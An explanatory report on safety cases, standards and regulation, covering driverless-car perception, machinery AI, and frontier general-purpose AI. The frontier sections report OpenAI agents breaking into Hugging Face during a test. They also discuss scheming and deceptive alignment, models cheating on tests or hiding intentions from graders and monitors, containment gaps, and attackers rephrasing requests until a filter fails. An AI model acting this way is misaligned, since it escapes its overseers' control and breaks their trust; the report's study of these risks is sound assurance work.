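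This is good evidence that the cars were safer than human drivers in those conditions, though Waymo's own staff did the analysis. The cars haven't yet driven far enough to show whether they cause fewer deaths. At the American average of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused less than one death over that distance. A fleet would have to drive about 230 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it does better than this average.

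The crash record also can't show whether the safety case helped. The comparison is between driverless cars and human drivers, and they differ in many ways besides the safety case. Waymo's cars have lidar, don't get drunk and operate only in areas the company has chosen. The cars might have had the same record without a safety case, or a much worse one if writing the safety case led engineers to fix something important.

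Comparing Waymo with a company that has no safety case wouldn't show whether safety cases make cars safer, because the two fleets would also differ in their sensors, software, roads and remote support. A company couldn't easily test this itself either. It would need two teams to develop the same car separately, one with a safety case and one without, and then drive both versions far enough to compare their rates of serious crashes.

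It would be more practical to record every design change prompted by a gap in the safety case. If an engineer adds a map because she can't support the claim that the camera finds every sign, the team could run the old and new designs through the same recorded journeys and count the signs each one misses. An independent group would have to judge whether ordinary testing would have exposed the problem anyway. This wouldn't show how many deaths were prevented, but after a few dozen changes the company would know whether writing the safety case had improved the car.

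## Assessment, approval and later changes

Even with standards and safety cases, somebody has to decide whether a car with the stop-sign detector may go on sale. This may be the maker, a private company or a government body, depending on the product and the country. The decision is based on evidence about one trained network, which the maker will probably want to replace within months.

### Who judges the work

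| Judge | What they examine | What a favourable result means |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reviewer: a colleague who did not produce the work | Single work products, such as the data requirements | The company is satisfied with this document |
| Independent assessor: another department or an outside firm | Whether the work products and the argument support the safety claim | A recommendation to accept the detector, perhaps with conditions |
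| Certification body: usually a private company | Conformity with a named standard, within a stated scope | A certificate that customers may ask for |
| Notified body: an organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products under a particular law | Whether the product meets that law's requirements | A certificate that the maker needs before it can sell certain products |
| Approval authority: a government body | Whether a type of vehicle meets a regulation | Permission to sell vehicles of that type |

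One organisation can have several of these roles. A testing company might be a notified body for machinery and also sell certificates for voluntary standards, but only its work as a notified body has legal force.

Assessors can be more or less independent of the developer. For its highest integrity level, ISO 26262 requires an assessor who is independent of the developers' department in management, resources and authority over release, but the assessor can work for the same company. An employee can read every log and talk to every engineer, while an outsider sees mostly what the company chooses to show. The outsider has less to lose by rejecting the detector, although the company usually pays for the assessment.

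ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anyone, so a certificate for ISO/PAS 8800 is the opinion of the body that issued it. It might cover a company's development process, with much the same limits as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, or it might cover one component, in which case someone examined that component's work products and assurance argument. Neither kind shows that a car is safe at stop signs, because the specification sets no limit on how many signs the car can miss.

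A buyer should ask which version of the network the assessor examined and under what assumptions. A certificate for a detector used in cars at up to 40 mph gives little support to a maker who wants to use the detector at 60 mph. The assessment report is usually more informative than the certificate because it can list the open problems.

### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body where governments agree on vehicle rules, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. They are the first global rules for systems that do all of the driving, whether or not a person must be able to take over on request. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the UN Regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles.

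The two texts share most of their technical content. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the main duties in the draft that went to the vote with minor changes. The questions in the table are invented.

| Duty | What the manufacturer has to do | Question about the stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Present claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk | Why should a network trained on German images find British signs? |
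| Safety management system | Manage safety from development to use, with regular internal and external audits | Who can order the withdrawal of a bad network? |
| Credible testing | Combine track tests, road tests and simulation, and show what the simulation can and can't predict | Does the simulator miss the same signs as the track test? |
| In-service monitoring and reporting | Investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and learn from them | How would the company learn of a missed sign if nobody crashed? |
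| Data storage | Record safety-related data in a standard format that others can retrieve | Can an investigator tell whether the car detected the sign? |

The rules' requirements for driving behaviour are qualitative. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". No clause sets a maximum number of collisions or missed signs. Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

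Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes the required safety level as freedom from unreasonable risk and performance at least as good as that of "a competent and careful human driver". This is stricter than matching the average of all drivers. Suppose human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours, the figure Werling and colleagues use, and drunk or distracted drivers cause a third of these in 5 percent of the hours. The other drivers then cause 100 injuries in 950 million hours, or about 105 per billion. A car that only matched the overall average would cause over 40 percent more of these injuries per hour than careful drivers do.

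The rules don't require this calculation or any other. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises an amendment to the official guidance. Under the amendment, manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the careful-driver level, and no approach counts as better than the others. As under UL 4600, two companies could therefore set quite different limits, and the authority would have to judge each argument.

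It can also run its own tests. GlobalAutoRegs summarises proposals for the guidance that let assessors choose scenarios in light of the claims in the safety case, whether inside the operational design domain, at its boundary or outside it. For a car that may not drive in heavy fog, an assessor could test its response to a stop sign in light fog, in fog at the permitted limit, and then in fog so thick that the car should refuse to continue. If the car collides with something in such a test, the manufacturer has to find the root cause. If the automated system contributed, the manufacturer must show how it dealt with the problem before the system can be approved.

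The proposals are less strict about who runs the tests. A laboratory can follow ISO/IEC 17025, the usual standard for competent and impartial testing, but it doesn't need to be accredited. An authority that receives results from the manufacturer's own laboratory should therefore check how the staff chose the signs and scored the images.

Monitoring has a similar weakness. Suppose dew makes a fleet miss one stop sign in 500, but nobody has yet been hurt. Under wording SAE proposed for the guidance, this would be an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity showed that it was. The wording sensibly avoids treating every small lapse as a danger, but the manufacturer does the first analysis and has a financial reason to find the risk low.

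A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, found that some requirements in UN Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment instructions, and vice versa. Japan asked for separate work on end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. Such a car has no stop-sign detector that could be assigned the 95 percent requirement, so much of its safety case would have to depend on how the whole car behaves.

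Learning during operation is also limited, because people need to know what has been assessed. If each car adjusted its network's weights as it drove, the test results in the safety case would soon be for a network that no car was using, and 1,000 cars could have 1,000 different networks. Cars can still collect images for the developers, who then train and test one new version for the whole fleet.

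### Approval and self-certification

UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Governments have six months from 30 July to object, according to the official notice (United Nations, 2026), and the Regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 vehicle agreement do so. It can therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, rather than after the wait of roughly one month given in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

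The Regulation is for countries with type approval, in which an authority examines a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. One country's authority grants the approval, and other countries that apply the Regulation recognise it. Switzerland asked whether the requirements on an authority's competence also apply to the countries that receive approved cars. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), Britain answered that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. A receiving country therefore depends on the skill of officials elsewhere, and a manufacturer with a weak safety case might look for the least demanding authority.

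The Global Technical Regulation belongs to a separate 1998 agreement, whose members decide how to put the regulation into national law. The regulation also has to work in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and regulators can investigate them afterwards. So the drafters replaced "approval authority" with "assessment" in one paragraph.

According to Sidley, the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. Federal law requires American vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and "free from unreasonable risk" is hard to turn into a test that gives the same result no matter who applies it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator, is instead updating its voluntary guidance, and safety cases are one of the proposed topics. The comment period runs until July 2027. China is preparing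 a national regulation that starts from the global text and adds more detailed provisions. The EU already has its own type-approval rules, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended in March.

Self-certification works fairly well for a requirement such as a maximum braking distance, because a regulator can buy the car and repeat the test. It works less well for a safety case, because if only the manufacturer's staff judge the argument before launch, outsiders may not read it until after a crash. A country that relies on self-certification could reduce this problem by requiring an independent assessment and a published summary of the safety case, while leaving the final declaration to the manufacturer.

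### An AI safety component in a machine

Now take the neural network that stops a robot when someone comes near. From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will apply to it in place of an older directive. Makers of most ordinary machines may assess their own products. Locherer and colleagues explain that a safety component based on machine learning needs a notified body, which can follow one of three routes:

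| Route | What the notified body examines | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Type examination (module B), followed by the maker's own production control (module C) | A sample of the product and its technical documentation | A camera system that the maker produces by the thousand |
| Full quality assurance (module H) | The maker's quality management system | A company with many similar models |
| Unit verification (module G) | The individual machine | A robot cell built for one factory |

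A manufacturer can make its case more easily by following harmonised standards, which are European standards that support an EU law. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, a product that conforms to it has a presumption of conformity. Authorities then treat the product as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. For example, a listed standard on emergency stop buttons could settle how the robot's button should work, but it wouldn't cover the network. The presumption also doesn't remove the need for a notified body.

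The learned part had no comparable shortcut when Locherer and colleagues wrote in 2026, and they counted the lack of harmonised standards among the main obstacles. ISO/IEC 42001, the data quality standards and TR 5469 are all finished, but completing an international document doesn't by itself create a presumption of conformity. The more relevant TS 22440 is still a draft. The maker therefore has to explain directly to the notified body why its data, tests and limits satisfy the law.

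The Machinery Regulation does not define "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", which could mean any network trained on data or only one that keeps learning after sale. The robot's network stops learning before it leaves the factory, so under the second reading its maker might not need a notified body. A cautious maker would assume the first reading, because the Regulation mentions machine learning in the same entries and a wrong guess could block sales.

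Locherer and colleagues also describe a second layer of assessment under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which classes safety components of this kind as high-risk. The provider needs a risk management system, controls on its data, technical documentation and a quality management system. The notified body can examine the datasets, ask for more evidence, get access to the model and require retraining if it finds the system inadequate. The maker then signs one declaration for both laws and applies the CE mark.

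That account predates the EU's 2026 Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that have their own safety laws. The political agreement behind the Omnibus was intended to go further for machinery, by leaving AI to the Machinery Regulation and letting the Commission add requirements there. A robot maker should therefore plan first for January 2027, and check the amended laws before paying for a separate assessment under the AI Act.

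### What a notified body lacks

Notified bodies have long experience with machines, but Locherer and colleagues found no detailed method that these bodies accept for AI. A national authority must assess and designate a body before it can do this work, and there may be too few qualified bodies.

The established tests can also fail to show whether a neural network is safe. An assessor might check a safety sensor by placing a black cylinder in front of it. For a conventional sensor, the cylinder is a reasonable substitute for an arm or a leg. But a network could learn to recognise that cylinder perfectly and still miss a worker kneeling under a grey blanket. A large catalogue of tests has the same problem if developers know what is in it.

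Locherer and colleagues suggest that assessors could create test data that the developer has never seen, or supervise projects closely from the start. Hidden data are probably the better check on performance, but they become less useful over time, because each company that fails will want to know why, and every explanation reveals something about the test. The assessors would have to keep collecting new images, and someone would have to pay for them.

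For the safety case they propose what they call an "efficient assurance argument", with four characteristics. The examples are invented.

| Characteristic | What it could mean for the robot |
|---|---|
| Development organised around the argument, with reusable tools and evidence | The company reuses a checked labelling tool and its record of known errors |
| Precise claims | The network detects a person within 2 metres in at least 99.9% of trials, instead of "reliably" |
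| Models and assumptions that someone can validate | A small, well-understood network, and a stated minimum light level that the assessor can measure |
| A rigorous chain of reasoning and evidence | Each result supports a named claim, and the argument explains why the claims together are enough |

They also want a shared catalogue of which models have worked for which tasks and environments. This could slowly give assessors the experience that Maibaum and colleagues feared they would never gain. But companies may be reluctant to contribute their failures, and a catalogue of only successes would make models look better than they are.

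Nobody has yet shown the proposal working, which is its main weakness. Locherer and colleagues find a large overlap between the argument and the documents that the two laws require, but they don't report a trial in which a notified body used the argument to accept or reject a product. Neither law mentions assurance arguments, so a maker who writes one still has to supply all the required documents. Locherer and colleagues acknowledge that small companies may struggle with the cost, and that factory owners may not want a supplier to monitor a robot on their premises for years.

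### Monitoring claims after release

Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety after the cars are on the road. It includes technical safety measures, guidance against misuse, collecting field data, using the data to evaluate risk, and taking countermeasures. It also covers retraining, renewed validation and approval, and release of the new version. The assurance argument needs periodic re-evaluation because a claim that was true may become false within months.

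Engineers watch for this with safety performance indicators, which UL 4600 also uses. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold that shows when a claim in the safety case no longer holds, unlike an ordinary performance measure such as the share of frames in which the network finds a sign. Locherer and colleagues give the example of a person detector that misses someone in five successive frames. If this happens, the team has to look for the cause and may have to update the system.

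The same trigger can work for stop signs. At 30 frames a second, five frames last a sixth of a second, during which a car at 40 mph travels 3 metres. The car needs about 71 metres to stop and should detect the sign from 80 metres away, which leaves a margin of 9 metres. Missing the sign in the first five frames uses up a third of that margin, so the trigger gives a warning while the car still has room to stop.

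It can also test an assumption. Suppose the safety case includes the claim that the network misses 5 percent of frames and that these misses are independent. Five misses in a row should then occur in about one approach in 26,000, which is once in 5,200 hours of driving if a car approaches five signs an hour. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive two hours a day should report this about once every two and a half days. If the fleet reports it 50 times a day, at least part of the claim is false, even if no car has driven through a sign.

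But the car can count a missed sign only if something later reveals the miss. If the network finds a sign late, software can go back through the earlier frames and count the misses. If the network never finds the sign, the car needs a map or another sensor to detect the error. The indicator would therefore work worst for the temporary signs at roadworks that the network tends to miss and the map tends to omit. The company could send a car with a human observer past a sample of roadworks to estimate how many misses the indicator doesn't count.

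Other indicators are meant to detect risky driving in general. In research that the European Commission presented in October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time until a collision at current speeds both helped to separate crashes from normal driving. The dataset had 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance measure would rank the crash as riskier 88.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

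That result is useful for comparing months or software versions, but it is a poor basis for reacting to single events. Suppose a threshold flags 80 percent of the moments before crashes and 20 percent of ordinary moments, and one moment in 100,000 precedes a crash. The system would raise about 25,000 false alarms for each correct one. If the number of alarms doubled after an update, the increase would still deserve investigation.

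### What one retraining changes

Suppose the field data show that the detector often misses hand-held signs. The team adds 2,000 images of them and retrains the network, leaving the camera, the limits and the rest of the software unchanged. Retraining may change every weight, so the network may now respond differently to ordinary signs too. The table covers the claims in the stop-sign argument.

| Claim | What retraining does to it | What the team has to redo |
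|---|---|---|
| The allocated requirements keep missed signs within the permitted rate (assumption) | Nothing directly, but the field data may contradict it | Recalculate the rate with the observed share of hand-held signs |
| A network that meets the model requirements meets the allocated ones (1.1) | It stands if it was sound before | Tighten the requirements if they allowed the fault through |
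| The data represent UK roads (1.2.1) | New images may bring label errors or duplicates of test images | Check the new labels, the balance and any overlap between datasets |
| The training choices are sound (1.2.2) | The log describes an older network | Record the new choices and repeat the internal tests |
| The network meets its requirements on independent images (1.2.3) | All earlier results concern different weights | Repeat every test, including haze, with signs the developers haven't used |
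| It performs equally well in the car (1.3) | Its outputs and confidence scores have changed | Compare the two computers again, then repeat the system tests and selected vehicle tests |

Evidence about the brakes, the camera's resolution and the protection of the computer's memory can stay as it is. The team can also keep its tests of the braking software on recorded inputs, provided the new network's outputs stay within the range those tests covered.

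Testing only the hand-held signs would be a serious mistake, because the update can also change how well the network finds ordinary signs. Suppose the old network found 962 of 1,000 ordinary signs and the new one finds 968 of the same 1,000. The new network may have gained 20 signs that the old one missed and lost 14 that the old one found. Two equally good networks would differ by at least six signs about 40 percent of the time, so the improvement may be luck. If all 14 lost signs have faded paint, the update has introduced a new danger even though the total rose.

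Comparing results on the same signs is a good way to find such losses, but those signs can't provide fresh evidence if the developers have studied them. A company that releases a new network every month and tests each on 1,000 new signs needs 12,000 signs a year. The expense gives it a reason to release fewer updates, which delays fixes for known faults. Between releases, the company could reduce the risk from hand-held signs by lowering the car's speed near roadworks.

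### Agreeing changes in advance

Medical regulators can avoid a full new review of each update. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. Under its guidance on AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the plan should contain a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make a listed change without a new marketing submission, provided it follows the protocol.

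For software that looks for tumours in scans, the plan might allow retraining on images from more hospitals. The protocol could require independently labelled scans, a minimum detection rate for each type of scanner, and no loss of performance for any patient group. If the maker wanted the software to look for a different disease, it would have to go back to the FDA.

A similar plan for the stop-sign detector could allow new training images but no change to the maximum speed, the country or the type of network. It would set separate limits for missed signs, false detections and location errors, and require the team to report results for each condition. It should specify where the fresh test images come from and when the company must return a car to the previous network. The authority would review these rules once, and could later audit whether the company followed them.

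The AI Act has a related provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. Changes to these systems don't count as a substantial modification, which would need a new assessment, if the provider determined them in advance and the first conformity assessment covered them. In spring 2026, the UN rules' drafters listed system updates, and the thresholds for them, among the subjects for later work, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

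In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed requiring car makers to have an AI management system covering data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the proposal is partly meant to avoid product-specific AI tests and the re-approval of model updates. This would save a lot of work but give less protection than the FDA's approach. As with ISO/IEC 42001, an orderly management system doesn't show that a particular network can detect faded signs. An FDA plan names the device, the permitted changes and the tests each new version must pass.

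Even a detailed plan covers only the changes and dangers that the company foresaw. If the field data show that dew makes signs look black, retraining on dewy signs might fall within the plan, but the plan's tests would include none. The company would need to add a test and explain to the authority why the old ones had missed the problem. If retraining didn't solve it and the car needed an infrared camera, the whole argument about what the car can see would have to go back for approval.

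## General-purpose AI, for which product safety standards are missing

The stop-sign detector performs one task, so a team can plan its tests and even its updates in advance. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can use the same weights to write an essay, summarise a patient's notes and operate a company's software. Developers and governments call the most capable of these models frontier AI. No international standard appears to set product safety requirements for them, because the steps such a standard relies on mostly fail when applied to them.

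### Where the usual steps fail

| Step | Stop-sign detector | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Name the intended function | Find stop signs | Do whatever the user asks |
| Bound the input space | Roads, weather and signs in one country | Any text, image or web page |
| Set requirements before training | Detect signs from 80 metres in 95% of frames | Developers learn afterwards what the model can do |
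| Allow for misuse | Someone covers a sign or puts up a fake one | Users ask for help with a crime and keep rephrasing the request |
| Agree on a tolerable rate of harm | Compare the car with human drivers | No accepted figure exists for the worst harms |

Hazard analysis starts from a function and identifies how it could fail. When the detector misses a sign, it has clearly failed. But if a general-purpose model explains how a virus spreads, the answer might help a nurse or someone planning an attack, and a tester can't tell which from the answer alone.

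Developers train these models on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and discover the resulting abilities later. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model's risks can change with its prompts, further training and scaffolding, which is the software that gives a model tools and memory. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may not control when the model changes.

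Misuse also makes ordinary test statistics misleading, because an attacker can keep trying until something works, whereas a hedge hides a sign from a detector only by chance. If a filter stops 99.9 percent of dangerous requests, someone who tries 1,000 different wordings still has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through, assuming the attempts are independent.

Researchers don't yet agree on what to count when setting a tolerable rate. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage as an example of a catastrophe. Another influential paper from the same year, by Clymer and colleagues, sets the level at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage.

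These problems concern the model as a whole. If a robot maker uses a general-purpose model to detect people near the robot's arm, that use has a specific hazard, and the machinery standards apply to the model as they would to any other network. The maker would probably struggle to keep such a model out of class III.

### What the existing standards cover

Feakins and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that frontier AI lacks the established standards that other industries derive their safety requirements from. The drafts described earlier wouldn't fill this gap, because they deal with safety functions, cars or aircraft.

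Developers do use management and security standards, but neither kind limits what a model may help people do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 among its influences. Security standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 help a company protect its information, which could include a model's weights.

### Three proposals for safety cases

Without a product standard to conform to, a developer can still try to argue that its model is safe enough. Buhl and colleagues made an early and influential proposal for doing this. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli, Hawkins and others, extended the University of York's earlier work to general-purpose models. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". In 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed reusable templates.

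| Proposal | Top claim | Supporting arguments | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buhl and colleagues | The system does not pose unacceptable risk in its deployment | It can't cause catastrophic harm, its safeguards are effective, or it won't use its abilities that way | Risk identification, expert advice, evaluations, attempts by outsiders to provoke bad behaviour, and forecasts of later improvements |
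| BIG argument | Broadly, the whole system is safe and ethically acceptable in its setting | Linked arguments about ethics, the system and the AI model inside it | Evidence for each level, such as hazard analyses and model tests |
| Lee and colleagues | Deploying or operating the system does not pose unacceptable risk | Demonstration, comparison, causal explanation, risk assessment or appeal to accepted norms | Seven families, including tests, studies of the model's internals, expert judgement and field data |

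Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anyone with a free account can use. It relies on an "inability argument", which is that the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm. Experts choose red lines, such as a certain level of skill at cyberattacks, and evaluations show that the model stays below them. The case includes a margin for a year of better prompting and scaffolding, after which the developer has to write a new safety case.

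The sketch defines unacceptable risk as a chance of 1 in 10 million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. By the rule for failure-free testing, showing directly that a model is below this limit would take 30 million years without such an event. Running more copies of the model wouldn't shorten the test, because the limit applies to all of them together. The argument therefore depends entirely on the inference from "below the red lines" to "less than 1 in 10 million", which no evaluation in the sketch tests. Buhl and colleagues don't claim that their example would be sufficient, even for near-future models.

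An inability argument also works only until the model can do the dangerous thing. The developer then has to argue that safeguards will stop it or that the model won't try, and Buhl and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to assure this reliably.

The BIG argument accounts better for the setting in which a model is used. A model that suggests drug doses poses different risks in a pharmacology class and on a hospital ward, and a safety case for the whole system has to include the nurse who checks the dose. But this approach works best when somebody knows the setting. For a chatbot open to the public, the developer can describe the users only in very general terms.

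Lee and colleagues offer four patterns for problems that older safety cases rarely faced: discovering abilities through testing, judging risk without known right answers, handling updates, and deciding whether a risk falls below a threshold. They apply their approach to a government system that uses AI to evaluate tenders. A tender may have no agreed correct score, so the developer argues that the AI is no worse than the existing process.

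Such comparisons are often the only ones available, but they depend on the baseline. If people already reject good tenders, an AI that rejects them just as often will pass. The risk can also creep up if each version is compared only with the last. If a rule allows each update to be up to 5 percent riskier than its predecessor, 15 updates can double the original risk. A developer should also compare each version with a fixed baseline.

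### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues support using safety cases for frontier AI but think most published examples leave out much of what makes a safety case useful. They object mainly to these examples' focus on the moment of release. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the argument. In much of the frontier AI literature, the argument is instead that a finished model is safe because evaluators didn't find it doing anything dangerous.

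They also find the hazard analysis too limited. A model trained towards a badly specified goal might cause small harms in some settings and enormous ones in others. Researchers who consider only events with thousands of deaths may miss this fault while its effects are still small. Flattery can also cause harm well short of a catastrophe, for example when a model agrees with everything a distressed user writes.

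Even the arguments are sometimes incomplete. One published template links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without an argument for why that evidence is enough. None of the frontier AI safety case research that Feakins and colleagues list had been formally peer reviewed.

Their remedies come from established practice:

- Developers identify hazards at the start and keep a hazard log, which records each hazard and who has to deal with it.
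- They try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce its likelihood or severity, and then document the risk that remains.
- A named risk owner decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it.
- The safety case covers development, deployment and use, until the developer retires the model.

They illustrate this with a Goal Structuring Notation diagram of two hazardous events. One is a model helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under observation while pursuing different aims. For weapons, they start from the training data, which contain dangerous information that developers can't fully remove. Training on human feedback reduces the risk, and training the model to reason about safety rules reduces it further.

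The example is clear, but it doesn't solve the hardest problem. Its top goal, that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", sets no tolerable rate, and its steps don't show how much risk remains. Feakins and colleagues illustrate risk reduction with work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut the rate of scheming, meaning covert pursuit of a model's own aims, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent in tests. If a model performs 10 million tasks a day, even a rate of 0.1 percent would mean 10,000 incidents a day, though tests designed to provoke scheming may exaggerate how often it happens in ordinary use.

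For risks that nobody can eliminate, they recommend the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". A developer may stop when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This avoids rejecting every model that has any chance of causing a catastrophe. But the developer would be weighing its own costs against harm to other people, so a regulator or another outsider would need to check the decision.

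The best reply to the critique is that knowing how a model was made reveals less about its behavior than it would for an engine. Engineers can predict from a fan blade's thickness and material how it will respond to a bird strike. No comparable theory predicts from a training dataset whether a model will deceive its users, so the developer has to rely more on tests of the finished model. Buhl and colleagues had also noted that some safety cases begin before development and stay up to date throughout a system's life. They used deployment as their main example, not as the only stage that matters.

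That reply explains the emphasis on testing, but it doesn't justify leaving out development. A record of the training rewards can help evaluators decide what to test. For example, if a model was rewarded for passing software tests by any means, they should check whether it cheats. Feakins and colleagues are therefore largely right about what to add, but the resulting argument still won't be as strong as one for an engine.

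The objection to turning successful arguments into fixed rules is less convincing. It rests on a fear of losing the flexibility that makes safety cases useful, but engineers have often turned lessons from earlier projects into standards. For example, a rule requiring evaluators to record how many attempts they gave a model would still leave developers free to argue about what the results mean.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

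Safety during training became a more urgent concern in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test. An argument that a model is safe to release would have come too late to prevent the break-in. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

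The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, attack their own containment systems to find gaps, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. They should also hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, since a model that earns rewards for acceptable reasoning may learn to conceal its intentions.

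*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that several senior managers would review the safety case and that each could veto the run. An affected run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. A veto protects against one overconfident manager, but all the reviewers work for the company that wants the model.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", which is a fair description. The guidelines specify what the documentation should contain but don't set a risk limit or explain why the listed measures would together be enough. They also exclude deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls them a good list but doubts that doing everything on it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants an attempted breach to count as an incident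 even when a safeguard stops it. That makes sense because a near miss can reveal a hazard before anyone is hurt.

By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, including containment and monitoring, so that one failure isn't enough to cause harm. But the layers could fail together, as two detectors trained on the same images can, because a model clever enough to hide its intentions from a monitor may also be clever enough to find a gap in its containment.

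Outsiders have begun to test some of the claims. Four organisations signed agreements with OpenAI in November, and Apollo Research will examine these claims, as listed by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Evaluators could detect the reasoning behind it.

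The claim about detection matters most, because the tests and internal records are reassuring only if someone would have noticed subversion. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the gaps affect its conclusions, which gives readers some protection. Mowshowitz argues that this is still less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

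### Company policies and the European code

Many other documents about frontier AI safety are company policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company said in August it would rewrite, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. Buhl and colleagues explain that following such a policy isn't a safety case, because the developer must also show that the thresholds are set at the right level and that a model below them is safe enough.

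In 2025, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Anthropic's policy went further and called for an "affirmative case" that would identify the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for something closer to a safety case. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for these models. The developer of a model with systemic risk sends the EU's AI Office a report that describes the model, its evaluations and its safeguards. In the report, the developer must also justify why the remaining risks are acceptable, include safety margins and state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

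OpenAI has committed to reconsider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must revise a report sooner if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. The requirement to revise sooner matters more, because a developer may release several versions in six months.

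| Document | What it is | What a full safety case would add |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | A company policy | An argument about one particular model |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | A company policy that explains compliance with European and Californian rules | An argument about one particular model |
| System card, which a developer publishes with a new model | Mostly evaluations and a description of safeguards | Reasons why the results are enough |
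| OpenAI's September guidelines | A list of contents for a training safety case | A risk limit and an argument that the measures meet it |
| Model report under the European code | The closest to a safety case | An explicit chain from each claim to its evidence |

A developer could write its model report as a full safety case, but the code doesn't require this. The code also lets developers define acceptable risk for themselves. The AI Office therefore faces the same difficulty as an authority assessing a driverless car, but has less experience with comparable products.

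### What a standard could fix now

A useful standard could start by defining terms such as "incident". If one company counts only successful breaches and another, more careful company also counts blocked attempts, the first may report three incidents and the second 300. A common definition, severity scale and reporting deadline would make the figures easier to compare. The European code already sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents, ranging from two to 15 days depending on the harm.

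A standard could also require evaluation records to include the exact model version, the tools it had, the number of attempts, the scoring method and any signs that the model recognised the test. It could just as easily require independence. People who didn't train the model should run or repeat the most important evaluations and be free to publish unfavourable results.

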